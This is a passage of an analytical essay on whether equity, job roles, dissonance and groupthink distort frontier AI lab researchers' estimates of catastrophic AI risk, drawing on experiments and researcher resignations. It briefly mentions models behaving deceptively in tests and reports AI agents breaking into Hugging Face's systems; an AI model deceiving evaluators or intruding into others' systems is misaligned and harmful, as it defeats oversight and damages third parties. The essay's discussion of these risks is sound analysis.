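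An evaluator at a frontier lab is in much the same position as the auditor, so paying her in cash, as Scholl proposed, might leave much of her bias in place. A confidential survey would not reveal that bias either, because if her sincere beliefs have shifted, she will report the shifted beliefs.

### Voters who received shares

None of these participants owned an asset whose value depended on the answer. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) studied a situation closer to that of an employee with equity. Before the 2015 Israeli election, Jha and Shayo randomly assigned Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to likely voters and gave them incentives to trade actively for up to seven weeks. The only information they sent was financial. The voters who took part in the market shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process.

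The experiment gave nobody a direct financial reason to vote either way. Jha and Shayo found that it worked by reducing opposition to concessions for peace and by changing people's awareness of the wider economic risks of conflict. The result suggests that owning an asset can affect what people think about a large public question even when their opinion cannot change the asset's price, as with a junior lab researcher.

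It is less clear that this was bias. A voter who follows share prices for seven weeks may change her mind because she learns, correctly, that conflict is bad for business. The same ambiguity would arise at a lab, where a researcher with shares has a reason to read about revenue, competitors and the benefits customers get from the models. What she reads may well be accurate, but her view could still become lopsided if she spends less time than before reading about ways the systems might escape control.

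Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects. Voters with Palestinian assets were more likely to connect the assets' performance with peace, but they were also less engaged in the experiment. Israeli stocks performed better over the period. If hope for their own investments fully explained the effect, the voters who saw the closest link to peace might have changed their views the most, although their lower engagement could have offset this.

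The change in Israel also made people more concerned about a danger. Conflict threatened the assets, so their owners had a reason to take it seriously. Equity in a lab might likewise make staff more alert to dangers that threaten its value, such as a serious accident, a lawsuit or a public backlash. Human extinction would also wipe out the shares, but employees without shares would lose just as much that mattered to them. Slowing down to prevent extinction, however, would cost shareholders more than anybody else. Equity therefore adds much more to a researcher's reasons for hoping that a slowdown is unnecessary than to her reasons for fearing extinction.

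### Bets by Google employees

Google ran an internal prediction market in which staff could bet on future events. A contract in such a market typically pays out if the event happens, so its price can serve as a rough estimate of the event's probability. Over two and a half years, 1,463 employees placed bets in a play currency called Goobles (Battelle, 2008, *Prediction Markets at Google*). Questions included whether the company would open an office in Russia and how many people would be using Gmail at the end of the quarter.

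Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed trades by Google employees and found several biases, most notably optimism. As a hypothetical example, if contracts on good news for Google sell at a price that implies a 60% chance, but the good news arrives only half the time, the traders are too optimistic by ten percentage points. The optimism was significantly greater on days when Google's share price was rising, and newly hired employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades.

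The link between the share price and optimistic bets is what one would expect if money influenced employees' judgement. Employees who owned shares were richer on days when the price rose, and they may have found it easier to believe that other things at the company would go well too. The measure of bias compares the bets with what later happened, so the link can't simply reflect good news that justified both the price rise and the optimism. But the price rises weren't randomly assigned, and a cheerful mood around the office could have produced the same pattern even among people who owned no shares.

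Slow drift doesn't easily explain why new hires at Google were more optimistic about the company than long-serving employees. If working there had gradually made people more optimistic, we would expect the reverse. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to apply, or newcomers may have known less about how often projects run late. In Google's market and others like it, the mispricing generally shrank over time, and more experienced traders bet against it.

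That correction depended on feedback. A trader who overestimated Gmail's growth found out at the end of the quarter. A lab researcher gets similar feedback when she predicts how a model will score on a test, and she may become very good at such predictions over time. She gets no comparable feedback on her estimate of extinction risk, so if she arrives with the newcomer's optimism, experience is much less likely to correct it.

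Cowgill and colleagues also found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of one another. The researchers had a record of past office moves, and Google (2008) reported on its blog that the correlation began shortly after people were seated near each other. This suggests that proximity brought their bets into line, rather than that teams who already shared the same views were sitting together. Proximity didn't necessarily make the bets worse, since neighbours can pass on useful information as easily as misplaced enthusiasm.

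Cowgill and colleagues noted that participation and success in trading were both skewed towards engineers and quantitatively minded staff. This helps the comparison with frontier labs, because these traders are closer to AI researchers in training and temperament than business students or voters are. The subject of the bets is less comparable, because it is easier to be slightly too optimistic about a launch date, in a game played for Goobles, than about whether one's employer might help cause human extinction.

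### Homes that mortgage managers bought

One popular account of the 2008 financial crisis is that the bankers who bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors knew house prices were absurdly high, but carried on because the bonuses were good. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this account by looking up how mid-level managers in the business had handled their own homes between 2004 and 2006.

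A manager who privately expected a crash had good reason to sell her house or put off buying a larger one. But the average manager in the sample did not time the market or act cautiously in her own housing transactions, and some groups of managers were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. Cheng and colleagues concluded that an explanation of the crisis based on incentives must also consider what people believed.

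Like Moore and colleagues' experiment, this is evidence against knowing avoidance, and it involved much larger sums. People who thought they were selling bad investments would be unlikely to have put their own savings into the same market. This suggests that an insider at a frontier lab who makes a reassuring statement is likely to be sincere, but her sincerity is a poor guide to whether she is right.

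The study does not establish that the managers' pay or position caused their mistake. People who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgage securities. Millions of people with no connection to Wall Street made the same error, and a preliminary 2012 version by Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the managers had been more cautious, on average, than control groups with no inside knowledge. The average manager's job gave her no useful foresight, but it may not have made her judgment worse. The preliminary version did find that real estate lawyers, a sophisticated group outside the securities business, had done better with their own homes. That comparison reflects worse on the managers, though lawyers and managers differ in many ways besides their source of income.

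A similar test would be harder to run on AI researchers. A family can avoid a housing crash by renting for a few years, but no purchase pays off after human extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still has a 90% chance of needing a pension, so her retirement savings would reveal very little about her estimate. Knowing whether she sold her lab's shares when she had the opportunity would be more informative, but she might have sold for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a house or not wanting all her wealth in one company.

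### Experiments that found no bias towards good news

One way money could distort beliefs is by biasing how people revise them in response to new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability, and under it good and bad news of equal strength cancel out. Someone who gives good news its full weight but discounts bad news will drift toward optimism even if the evidence is balanced.

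The effect adds up quickly. Suppose a researcher starts with a risk estimate of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each reassuring result should halve the odds and each alarming one should double them, but she multiplies them by only 1.5 after an alarming result. After one result of each kind, her odds are three-quarters of what they were and her estimate is about 16%. After four of each, her estimate is about 7%, although the evidence as a whole should have left it at 20%. She could still list all four alarming results and explain how each one raised her estimate.

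Some earlier experiments had suggested that people overweight good news about themselves, such as news about their abilities. Barron's *Belief updating* tested directly for this asymmetry with purely financial news and found no evidence of it. On average, participants' updating was close to Bayes' rule. Individuals varied a lot, so the average could have concealed a biased minority, but *Belief updating* reports no sign of a sizeable group who favoured good news.

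In *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, Coutts (2017) found the opposite asymmetry, with people giving more weight to bad news than to good. His experiment covered several contexts and varied the stakes. Some of the news concerned the participants themselves, some concerned their money, and some was neither good nor bad for them. If his participants were typical, a researcher with shares in her lab might overreact to a worrying test result.

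Di Tella, Perez-Truglia, Babino and Sigman (2015) reported that people form self-serving beliefs, which make selfishness more comfortable. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated the study with a larger sample and some design changes, and did not reproduce the main findings. If anything, participants' beliefs leaned the other way.

These results are a serious problem for any simple claim that people believe whatever pays them. They may conflict with the bargaining experiments because the evidence in those experiments was more ambiguous. Barron could compare people with Bayes' rule only because his task had a correct answer that he could calculate, which left participants little room for interpretation. The 27 pages of testimony left plenty of room, and so does most evidence about AI risk. If a model behaves deceptively in a new test, that might indicate a real danger or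 be an artefact of a strange prompt, and no formula determines how much it should change anyone's estimate. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for people who already believe in the bias, and confirming it would require an experiment that varied only the ambiguity.

Another possibility is that having a side matters more than having money. The players in the lawsuit had both. Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters had no financial interest in the truth of the motion, but they still persuaded themselves that their assigned side was right. Barron's participants, who had money at stake but no side to argue, showed no such self-persuasion. Babcock and colleagues also noted that paying players in dollars or in course points seemed to make no difference to the results, as one would expect if the role mattered more than the money. If this is right, a lab's equity may influence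 its researchers mainly by making them feel that the company's side is theirs. Giving up the shares would then help less than Scholl's argument implies.

Self-interest may sway beliefs about fairness more easily than beliefs about facts. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, who told participants that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work and asked what a person who had worked ten hours should get. The average answer was $35.24 when the participant was the one who had worked ten hours and $30.29 when it was someone else. Participants couldn't look up the right answer, and the same is partly true of a lab researcher's belief that her job is justified. Money could therefore affect that belief even if her estimate of the danger didn't change.

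### Direction, size and timing

The best-supported finding is that people who take a side in an ambiguous dispute tend to move towards that side and appear to believe what they end up saying. The evidence that money alone changes beliefs is much weaker, since careful experiments have found no effect or the reverse of the expected one. At a frontier lab, a capabilities researcher with a large shareholding has a role and an investment that both favour being less worried about AI risk. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour has the same kind of investment but a role that rewards finding problems, and these studies don't show which influence would be stronger.

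No study supports a figure for the size of belief drift. A gap of $21,783 in guesses about a lawsuit cannot be converted into percentage points of extinction risk. Effects were smaller than in the original work both when Hippel and Hoeppner looked more closely and when research moved from the laboratory to real debating competitions, so the early results are probably too large to use as a guide. The stakes also differ greatly, since players in the 1995 bargaining experiment had $10 to divide, while many Anthropic employees have equity worth millions. Larger stakes might strengthen wishful thinking or make people more careful, and the randomised studies used amounts far too small to show which.

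The evidence suggests that beliefs change quickly. Debaters shifted before they had heard the other side, neighbours at Google started to bet alike soon after moving desks, and new recruits were overrepresented among the optimists in Google's market. The longest of the randomised studies, *Valuing Peace*, involved seven weeks of trading, so the experiments did not test the common idea that a researcher's worry fades over several years. That idea could be accurate, but much of the change might equally happen between the job offer and the end of the first month.

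None of these studies tested AI researchers. The Google traders were the closest by profession, but they bet on office openings and Gmail. A frontier lab could run a much better experiment by randomly assigning new risk evaluators to receive equity or cash of similar value, then having them all judge the same ambiguous test results.

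## Justifying a job already taken

It is uncomfortable for a researcher to know that she has chosen to help build something she thinks might kill everyone. One way to feel better is to decide that the danger is smaller than it seemed. Joining a lab could therefore put pressure on her beliefs even if she owned no shares and never spoke to a colleague.

### Workers who choose how much danger to believe in

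The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this kind of pressure in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people prefer some beliefs to others, have some control over what they believe, and tend to keep a belief once they have adopted it. The workers in their model take a hazardous job knowing the true risk, then choose how dangerous to believe it is. Believing the job is safer makes it less frightening, but can later lead them to turn down safety equipment that is worth the money.

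The model has five main quantities: the true chance of an accident, the chance the worker believes she faces, the harm an accident would do her, the price of the equipment, and her distress from fear, which rises with the chance she believes she faces.

Suppose a worker has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost her $100,000. She has no protection in the first year. In the second, she can pay $4,000 for equipment that removes the risk, which is less than her expected loss of $10,000. But she will buy it only if she believes the chance is at least 4%, because 4% of $100,000 is $4,000. During the first year, her fear is as bad for her as losing $2,000 for every percentage point of risk she believes in. After that she either owns the equipment or thinks she is safe, so she is no longer afraid. The table leaves out the first year's accident risk, which is the same whatever she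 believes.

| Chance she believes | Fear in year one | Equipment in year two | Expected accident loss in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | $20,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| 4% (just enough to buy the equipment) | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

This worker does best by believing that there is no danger and going without protection. If fear cost her only $1,000 per percentage point of perceived risk, believing the risk was 4% would cost her $8,000 in total and she would buy the equipment, though she would still be underestimating the risk by more than half. Akerlof and Dickens used the model to argue for safety laws. If the law required her to use the equipment, she could still believe that there was no danger, and her total cost would fall to $4,000.

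Studies of real workers provide little evidence that people deny the dangers of their jobs outright. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which people in industries with more injuries were more likely to call their own jobs dangerous. In the safest industries, only 24% did. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier study by Viscusi with a similar result, in which workers who recognised a risk also received extra pay for it. Workers could still underestimate risk in general. If loggers and dressmakers all believed their risk was half its true level, the loggers would still report more danger. But factory workers also see colleagues get hurt, which must make denial difficult, whereas researchers at frontier labs have no such experience of extinction.

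Akerlof and Dickens' model needs to be changed before it fits a lab researcher. In their model, a worker who denies a danger risks being hurt herself. If a researcher talks herself out of another month of safety tests, almost all of the added risk falls on other people, so self-interest does less to stop her from deceiving herself.

Fear also works differently. The factory worker can escape the danger by resigning, whereas a researcher who leaves her lab is as exposed to human extinction as before, apart from whatever difference her own work made. People outside the labs have as much to fear and as much reason to look away. Unlike them, she knows that her job contributes to the danger. Psychologists would call her discomfort at acting against her own belief cognitive dissonance, and she might ease it by changing the belief.

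### One dollar, twenty dollars and 4,898 students

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the most famous dissonance experiment. Male Stanford students spent an hour on deliberately tedious tasks, first filling and emptying a tray of spools, then turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked the students what they really thought of the tasks.

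Students who had told no lie rated the tasks at −0.45 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, which was not significantly different, but those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith explained that $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie. A student who had lied for $1 didn't have that excuse, and could feel more consistent by deciding that the tasks had been quite interesting.

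If this applies to frontier labs, high pay would help keep researchers' beliefs about risk from drifting. A researcher who can tell herself that she does the work for the money has less need to think it is safe. Wishful thinking about equity would have the opposite effect. High pay may not protect the beliefs of someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe, though, because she is unlikely to accept money as a good reason for risking one.

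The experiment was small. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped seven of the 27 students in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group, leaving 20 in each. Some had been suspicious, but others had refused the money or told the woman the truth. Removing the students least willing to lie could by itself have made the remaining $1 group look more enthusiastic.

Later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead of payment, on the theory that people feel no need to justify something they had to do. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested that version in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that found a very large effect with only ten people per group. Students wrote arguments for a policy that most of them disliked, usually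 a rise in tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into.

| What students did | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Average rise in support for the policy (9-point scale) | How conflicted they felt (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
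| Argued for the policy on instruction | 4.44 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not significantly change their opinions. Arguing for the policy did, raising support for it by about half a point more than writing about something else. The students who argued for it still firmly opposed it, rating it about 2.6 out of 9 on average.

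The dissonance account still has some support. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and shifted towards what they had written, as the theory predicts. But they may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, as Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters seem to have done. If discomfort had caused the change, one might expect the most conflicted students to have moved furthest. Among those who were free to refuse, however, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to the policy. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about that result because they had not designed the study to examine feelings. Another possible explanation is that the students who hated the policy most felt the most conflict and were also the hardest to persuade.

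The replication did not support the theory's claim about free choice, which is the part that would make joining a lab relevant. It gives no reason to think that a researcher will lower her risk estimate merely because she took the job voluntarily. It does suggest that her view may shift a little if the job requires her to argue for things she doubts. Neither result is conclusive for a career, because writing about tuition fees for five minutes doesn't threaten a person's self-respect as a choice of career might. Vaidis and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison between $1 and $20.

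### Keeping the estimate and changing the reasons

Lowering the risk estimate is only one way to make the job easier to live with. In an example from FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a man who cares about animals and eats meat might decide that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm them, which lets him keep both his values and his diet. A lab researcher can likewise keep a high risk estimate and adopt some other belief that makes the job seem permissible.

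In Festinger and Carlsmith's account, a person can reduce dissonance without changing the belief that causes it. They treated dissonance as a function of D ÷ (D + C), where D is the weight of everything that conflicts with what the person has done and C is the weight of everything that supports it. Suppose a researcher's fear of catastrophe gives D a weight of 3 and her interest in the work gives C a weight of 1, so the ratio is 0.75. She could lower it to 0.5 either by worrying much less, so that D fell to 1, or by keeping her fear and finding reasons that raised C to 3. These weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them in a real person. But a survey of risk estimates could miss a good deal of self-justification of the second kind, which is not belief drift because it leaves the estimate unchanged.

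Jasmine Sun heard several such reasons in her interviews with lab researchers. She told 80,000 Hours that it was not uncommon for them to put the chance of AI killing everybody at something like 10%. She said she wouldn't build a technology if she believed that about it, so she asked them why they were doing it and whether it felt dissonant.

The more common answer was that the benefits would be worth the risks. Many hoped for an end to disease, very cheap goods, and lives of leisure in place of demeaning work. Sun also found a widespread belief that the path of technology is already set, so if one lab dropped out, the others would carry on. She said someone who believes this might reason that they could at least make the product safer by taking part, and might as well secure a financial stake in the future too. A few influential people in the wider AI world seemed not to mind whether humans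 stayed in charge, though Sun didn't think this was common inside the labs.

These conversations are good evidence that such reasons circulate at frontier labs, but poor evidence of how widespread they are or where they came from. Sun spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers for about an hour each. She gave no names or counts, and the fullest version of the "someone else will build it" reasoning is her own summary, not a quotation. Her question about dissonance also invited people to defend themselves. Above all, she met them after they had joined. A researcher who now says that AI is inevitable may have adopted the idea to feel better about her job, or may have taken the job because she already believed it.

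### Whether someone else would build it

Lab researchers may find it convenient to believe that someone else will build the technology if their lab doesn't, but that belief may still be true. Several companies are racing to build it, and the rest are unlikely to all stop because one did. But the belief leaves out when the others would build it and how carefully.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the more careful of two labs builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and 20% if the careless one does. If the careful lab quits, the careless lab will certainly build it, so the risk is 20%. If the careful lab stays, each lab is equally likely to build it first, which gives an average risk of 15%, but the competition makes both of them hurry. If hurrying adds 3 percentage points, the total is 18% and the careful lab was right to stay. If it adds 7, the total is 22%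 and the careful lab has made everyone less safe by staying. Somebody builds superintelligence in all of these cases, so the careful lab can't decide whether to stay just from knowing that somebody will.

An individual researcher has to ask a similar question about her own job. If she resigned, the lab would presumably hire somebody else, so her impact is only how much her work differs from what that person would do. This argument is reasonable for a job with hundreds of qualified applicants, but it is hard to reconcile with Sun's observation that frontier labs have offered packages of around $100 million because so few people can do the work. Labs would not offer that much if they thought the next applicant would be just as good.

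A researcher's claim that she is replaceable also conflicts with her claim that her presence helps, unless she can say what she does that a replacement wouldn't. She might be easy to replace as an engineer but be the only member of her team who would object to a dangerous release. In that case her justification depends on her making those objections, and it weakens every year that she doesn't make any.

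When Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he gave an unusually careful version of the argument that somebody else might build superintelligence anyway. He thought this was the only viable justification for building it, but he did not claim that inevitability made the work acceptable. He thought the medical and economic benefits could not currently justify the risk, even for people who cared only about themselves, because they would probably be better off waiting at least a few years to learn how to build it safely. He added that people can abuse the argument that somebody else might build it, for instance as cover for wanting to be part of the action.

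Carlsmith thought the proper solution was for governments and companies to make sure nobody built superintelligence until they understood it far better. He supported that, but did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the meantime. If every lab reasoned the same way, each might do well to stop and count on the others to follow. But he did not expect some of Anthropic's competitors to follow, because their statements suggest they would press ahead whatever anyone else did.

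He was less sure about Anthropic's overall effect. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he pointed out that a fair comparison must include whatever the company's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of counting on the company to do good things that would cripple it commercially. He thought it might someday be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race, even if no other company did.

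Jacob Coxon rejected the argument when he resigned from Anthropic, after three years of working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it gives a model most of its general ability. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and argued that anyone rushing to make superintelligence safe in the middle of a race should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available.

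He thought there was one. In his view, warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's systems, had made it more realistic for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. His question is a good reply to fatalism, because the race consists partly of people who think they can't affect it. In Akerlof and Dickens' model, fatalism is like believing that the safety equipment doesn't work, so a researcher can be frightened and still not buy it.

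But Coxon did not show that an agreement would hold. He doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He and Carlsmith both think that AI could destroy humanity and that the labs are taking unacceptable risks, and both want coordinated restraint. They disagree about whether someone with these worries should work at a lab in the meantime.

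Carlsmith could say that a replacement might not do his work on Claude's character as well. His argument does much less to justify the job of a pretraining researcher who worries about AI risk, because pretraining makes models more capable, which drives the race. She would need some further reason to think that her work reduced the danger.

### Telling judgement from rationalisation

The easiest thing to check is when a researcher first stated a belief. If she wrote in 2021 that staying out of the race would achieve nothing, she can't have invented the idea to excuse a job she took in 2024. Carlsmith set out his reasons before his first day at Anthropic, but after he had decided to join.

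A researcher who builds AI only because her competitors would build it anyway should want to stop if they agree to stop. She should also welcome a binding rule on every lab, even though it would probably reduce the value of her shares. Supporting such a rule is therefore better evidence that she believes the argument than saying she agrees with it. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, he repeated that he supported the right kind of global prohibition. He said he had hesitated over a clause that made lifting the ban depend on strong public support, and that he might still sign. His objection was specific enough that he could later act on it or drop it. A researcher who raised a new objection to every proposed agreement would be harder to believe.

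Sun's list suggests another sign. If a researcher says that AI is inevitable, switches to curing disease when someone challenges that, and switches to her own good influence when someone questions the cures, her decision probably doesn't depend on any of these reasons. People can have several good reasons for taking a job, but she should be able to say which of hers would lead her to resign if it no longer held. She should also accept the same reasoning from a capabilities researcher at the lab she trusts least, who can say just as truthfully that somebody else would do the work.

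Some of the evidence about whether researchers should stay at a lab doesn't depend on their motives. When a lab delays a model, outsiders can see whether its competitors slow down or rush to take its customers. When a senior researcher resigns, her former managers know how long they took to replace her and whether the project suffered. If competitors reliably filled every gap within weeks, the case for staying would be fairly strong, even if a researcher had adopted it only to ease her conscience.

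## The influence of colleagues and inside information

Researchers at a lab learn much of what they think about AI risk from one another, because many opinions on the subject are never published. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field to collect views that otherwise existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". New recruits join those conversations and may see less of the people who would dispute what they hear.

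### How colleagues change a researcher's mind

Deferring to able colleagues is often sensible because their opinions are evidence, but it's easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and halves the odds for each colleague who seems unworried. Five colleagues who reached their views independently would bring her estimate below 1%. If four of them picked up the view from the fifth, she should halve the odds only once, which gives about 11%. She can't easily tell which has happened if nobody wrote down their reasoning. Colleagues' views can also converge quickly. Employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets began to bet like their new neighbours soon after changing desks.

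Wanting to belong can affect a researcher's views even if nobody offers an argument. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic's case against such jobs, claims that working long hours among people on similar pay makes it harder to keep a clear perspective on safety. If most of her friends are also colleagues, an unpopular opinion puts more of her social life at risk than it would if she had friends elsewhere. The direction of the effect depends on the team, though. A safety group that admires people for spotting dangers could make a newcomer more worried.

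Loyalty to friends mostly affects what a researcher thinks of the company. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024 partly to become less biased. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day. Loyalty can also lower a researcher's risk estimate, because the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how carefully her friends and their managers behave.

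Concern for status affects what people say before it affects what they believe. Business Insider reported that Brundage mentioned a feeling within OpenAI that "speaking up has big costs" and that only some people could do it. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that he urged staff to raise concerns anyway and warned that the company would not make the right decisions if it succumbed to groupthink. A junior researcher who keeps quiet to protect her promotion hasn't changed her mind, but her silence may lead newcomers to think their colleagues are calmer than they are and to defer to a consensus that doesn't exist.

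Some insiders do speak up. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Such frankness from one senior person makes it harder for anyone at Anthropic to believe that all their capable colleagues are unworried, though it doesn't show that junior staff feel equally free to speak.

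A researcher can also lose touch with critics without meaning to. She is busy and can't discuss her work with them, so after a while she hears their arguments mainly from colleagues who reject them. Even if those colleagues summarize the arguments fairly, the critics aren't there to respond to objections.

### Bénabou's model of shared denial

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows how denial can spread through a group simply because its members depend on one another's decisions, even if they never defer to one another or try to fit in.

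In Bénabou's model, each member of a group decides whether to carry on with a joint project, which takes effort *c*. The project's value to each person is θ_H if conditions are good and θ_L if they are bad. Her own decision determines a share α of what she receives, and her colleagues' average decision determines the rest. Everyone initially believes that conditions are good with probability *q*, then sees the same news. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop, or persuade herself that it was good and carry on. Denial is tempting because people feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome, and these feelings have weight *s* in the model.

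The effect of one person's denial on colleagues depends on whether carrying on in bad conditions is still useful. If it is (θ_L is positive), colleagues who ignore bad news do some good, which makes the news less painful and easier to accept. Bénabou's examples include team sports, where a player benefits from team-mates who refuse to be discouraged. If carrying on is harmful (θ_L is negative), colleagues who ignore the news make matters worse. Accepting the news then also means accepting that those colleagues are about to do one harm, which gives each person more reason to ignore it. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

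For some values of *s*, a group can settle into either universal realism or universal denial, provided that

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

The right-hand side is the harm each person suffers from colleagues' denial when conditions are bad. It must exceed the initial chance of bad conditions multiplied by the gap between good and bad ones.

Suppose that *q* is 90%, θ_H is 10, θ_L is −10, α is 20%, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.25. The left-hand side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right-hand side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. The table shows how one researcher fares after bad news, assuming that denial carries no penalty of its own and that later payoffs count as much as present ones.

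| What colleagues do | What she does | Hope or dread | Effort | Final outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Accepts the news | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | Denies it | +2.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Carry on | Accepts the news | −2 | 0 | −8 | −10 |
| Carry on | Denies it | +2 | −1 | −10 | −9 |

Hope is worth a little less to her in the last row because her group habitually dismisses bad news. She knows that the good news she remembers may have been bad, so she is only 90% sure of it.

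If her colleagues accept the news, she does best to accept it too. If they deny it, she is one point better off joining them, although everyone then gets −9 when they could all have had 0. If she worked alone and bore the full consequences herself, denial would give her −8.5, so she would accept the news. With these numbers, universal realism and universal denial can both last if *s* is between about 0.19 and 0.3. Universal denial breaks down below that range, and universal realism breaks down above it.

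### What the model predicts for a frontier lab

According to Bénabou, the organisations most prone to shared denial work on new and complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and their members cannot easily leave. Frontier labs come close to fitting this description. Their researchers' wealth depends on decisions they make together, and unvested shares make it costly to leave. Everyone's safety depends on the same decisions, not just the researchers', so any extra temptation to deny the risk inside a lab must come from the shares, careers and reputations that would suffer if the company stopped.

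If the model is right, a lab could also be realistic about its products and deluded about catastrophe. When the bad news is that customers may not like a new AI model, colleagues who keep working on it might still improve it, so their optimism is harmless and doesn't spread. But if the AI model is dangerous, their optimism adds to the danger and can spread. A team's realism about sales forecasts is therefore little reason to trust its calm about extinction.

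Leaders have the most influence, since their mistakes can harm subordinates far more than subordinates' mistakes can harm them. Bénabou shows that under these conditions staff tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial. Coxon's impressions fit this only in part. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but voice their fear privately. In his resignation statement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks to civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood them.

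OpenAI, as Coxon describes it, might be a case of shared denial, but Anthropic would not be. In the simple version of Bénabou's model, people stop once they accept that continuing is harmful. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic accepted the danger but continued.

Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole firm, and he relied on case studies such as Enron and NASA's shuttle disasters. The experiments he cited found that people discount bad news about their own intelligence or looks, but Barron and Coutts later found no such bias in the average response to financial news. A second version of his model works without that bias. People avoid finding out, and ignorance spreads when one person's ignorance adds to the risks that others bear. At a lab, this might mean nobody is keen to run the test that would settle the question.

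In the model, members who have already put in their effort have a motive not to listen to people like Coxon, because a warning may only take away their hope. Before any news arrives, though, the same members would be better off agreeing to protect dissenters, because that protection makes denial harder to sustain.

### Leo Gao's account of safety research at the labs

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that conditions at the labs badly distort how people there think about safety research. He wanted more people to consider this before choosing where to work, and he listed examples when readers asked for them.

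Some of his examples concern which projects people choose. Safety researchers have an incentive to work on capabilities, or on something that helps capabilities or can go into a product. They can also easily end up justifying all their work by tiny improvements to something big, which leaves little room for more ambitious projects. A researcher could give in to both pressures without changing her estimate of the risk. But if she spends three years on improvements that the company can ship, she may learn little about the dangers those improvements wouldn't fix.

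Gao's other examples bear more directly on belief. If a method works on current models, researchers have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might fail on far more capable ones. They trust what they can observe much more than abstract arguments. They overestimate the value of knowledge inside the labs and dismiss outside work as irrelevant. They also come to think it is good for their company to go faster and win, which he considered a particular problem at Anthropic.

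Gao works for Anthropic's main competitor, so that last comparison deserves some caution. Coxon, who had worked at both companies but had been at Anthropic for only four months, made a similar complaint in general terms. He warned against using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Gao also said that typical lab staff often underpredict both progress in capabilities and scary alignment failures, and he didn't think this was a coincidence. The claim is testable, but he gave no figures. As the discussion acknowledged, many people outside the labs have underpredicted capabilities too, so that half of the claim may describe ordinary caution about dramatic forecasts. Underpredicting capabilities also fits better with a wish for dangerous systems to be further away than with belief in the company's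 marketing, since enthusiasts for a product usually expect too much of it.

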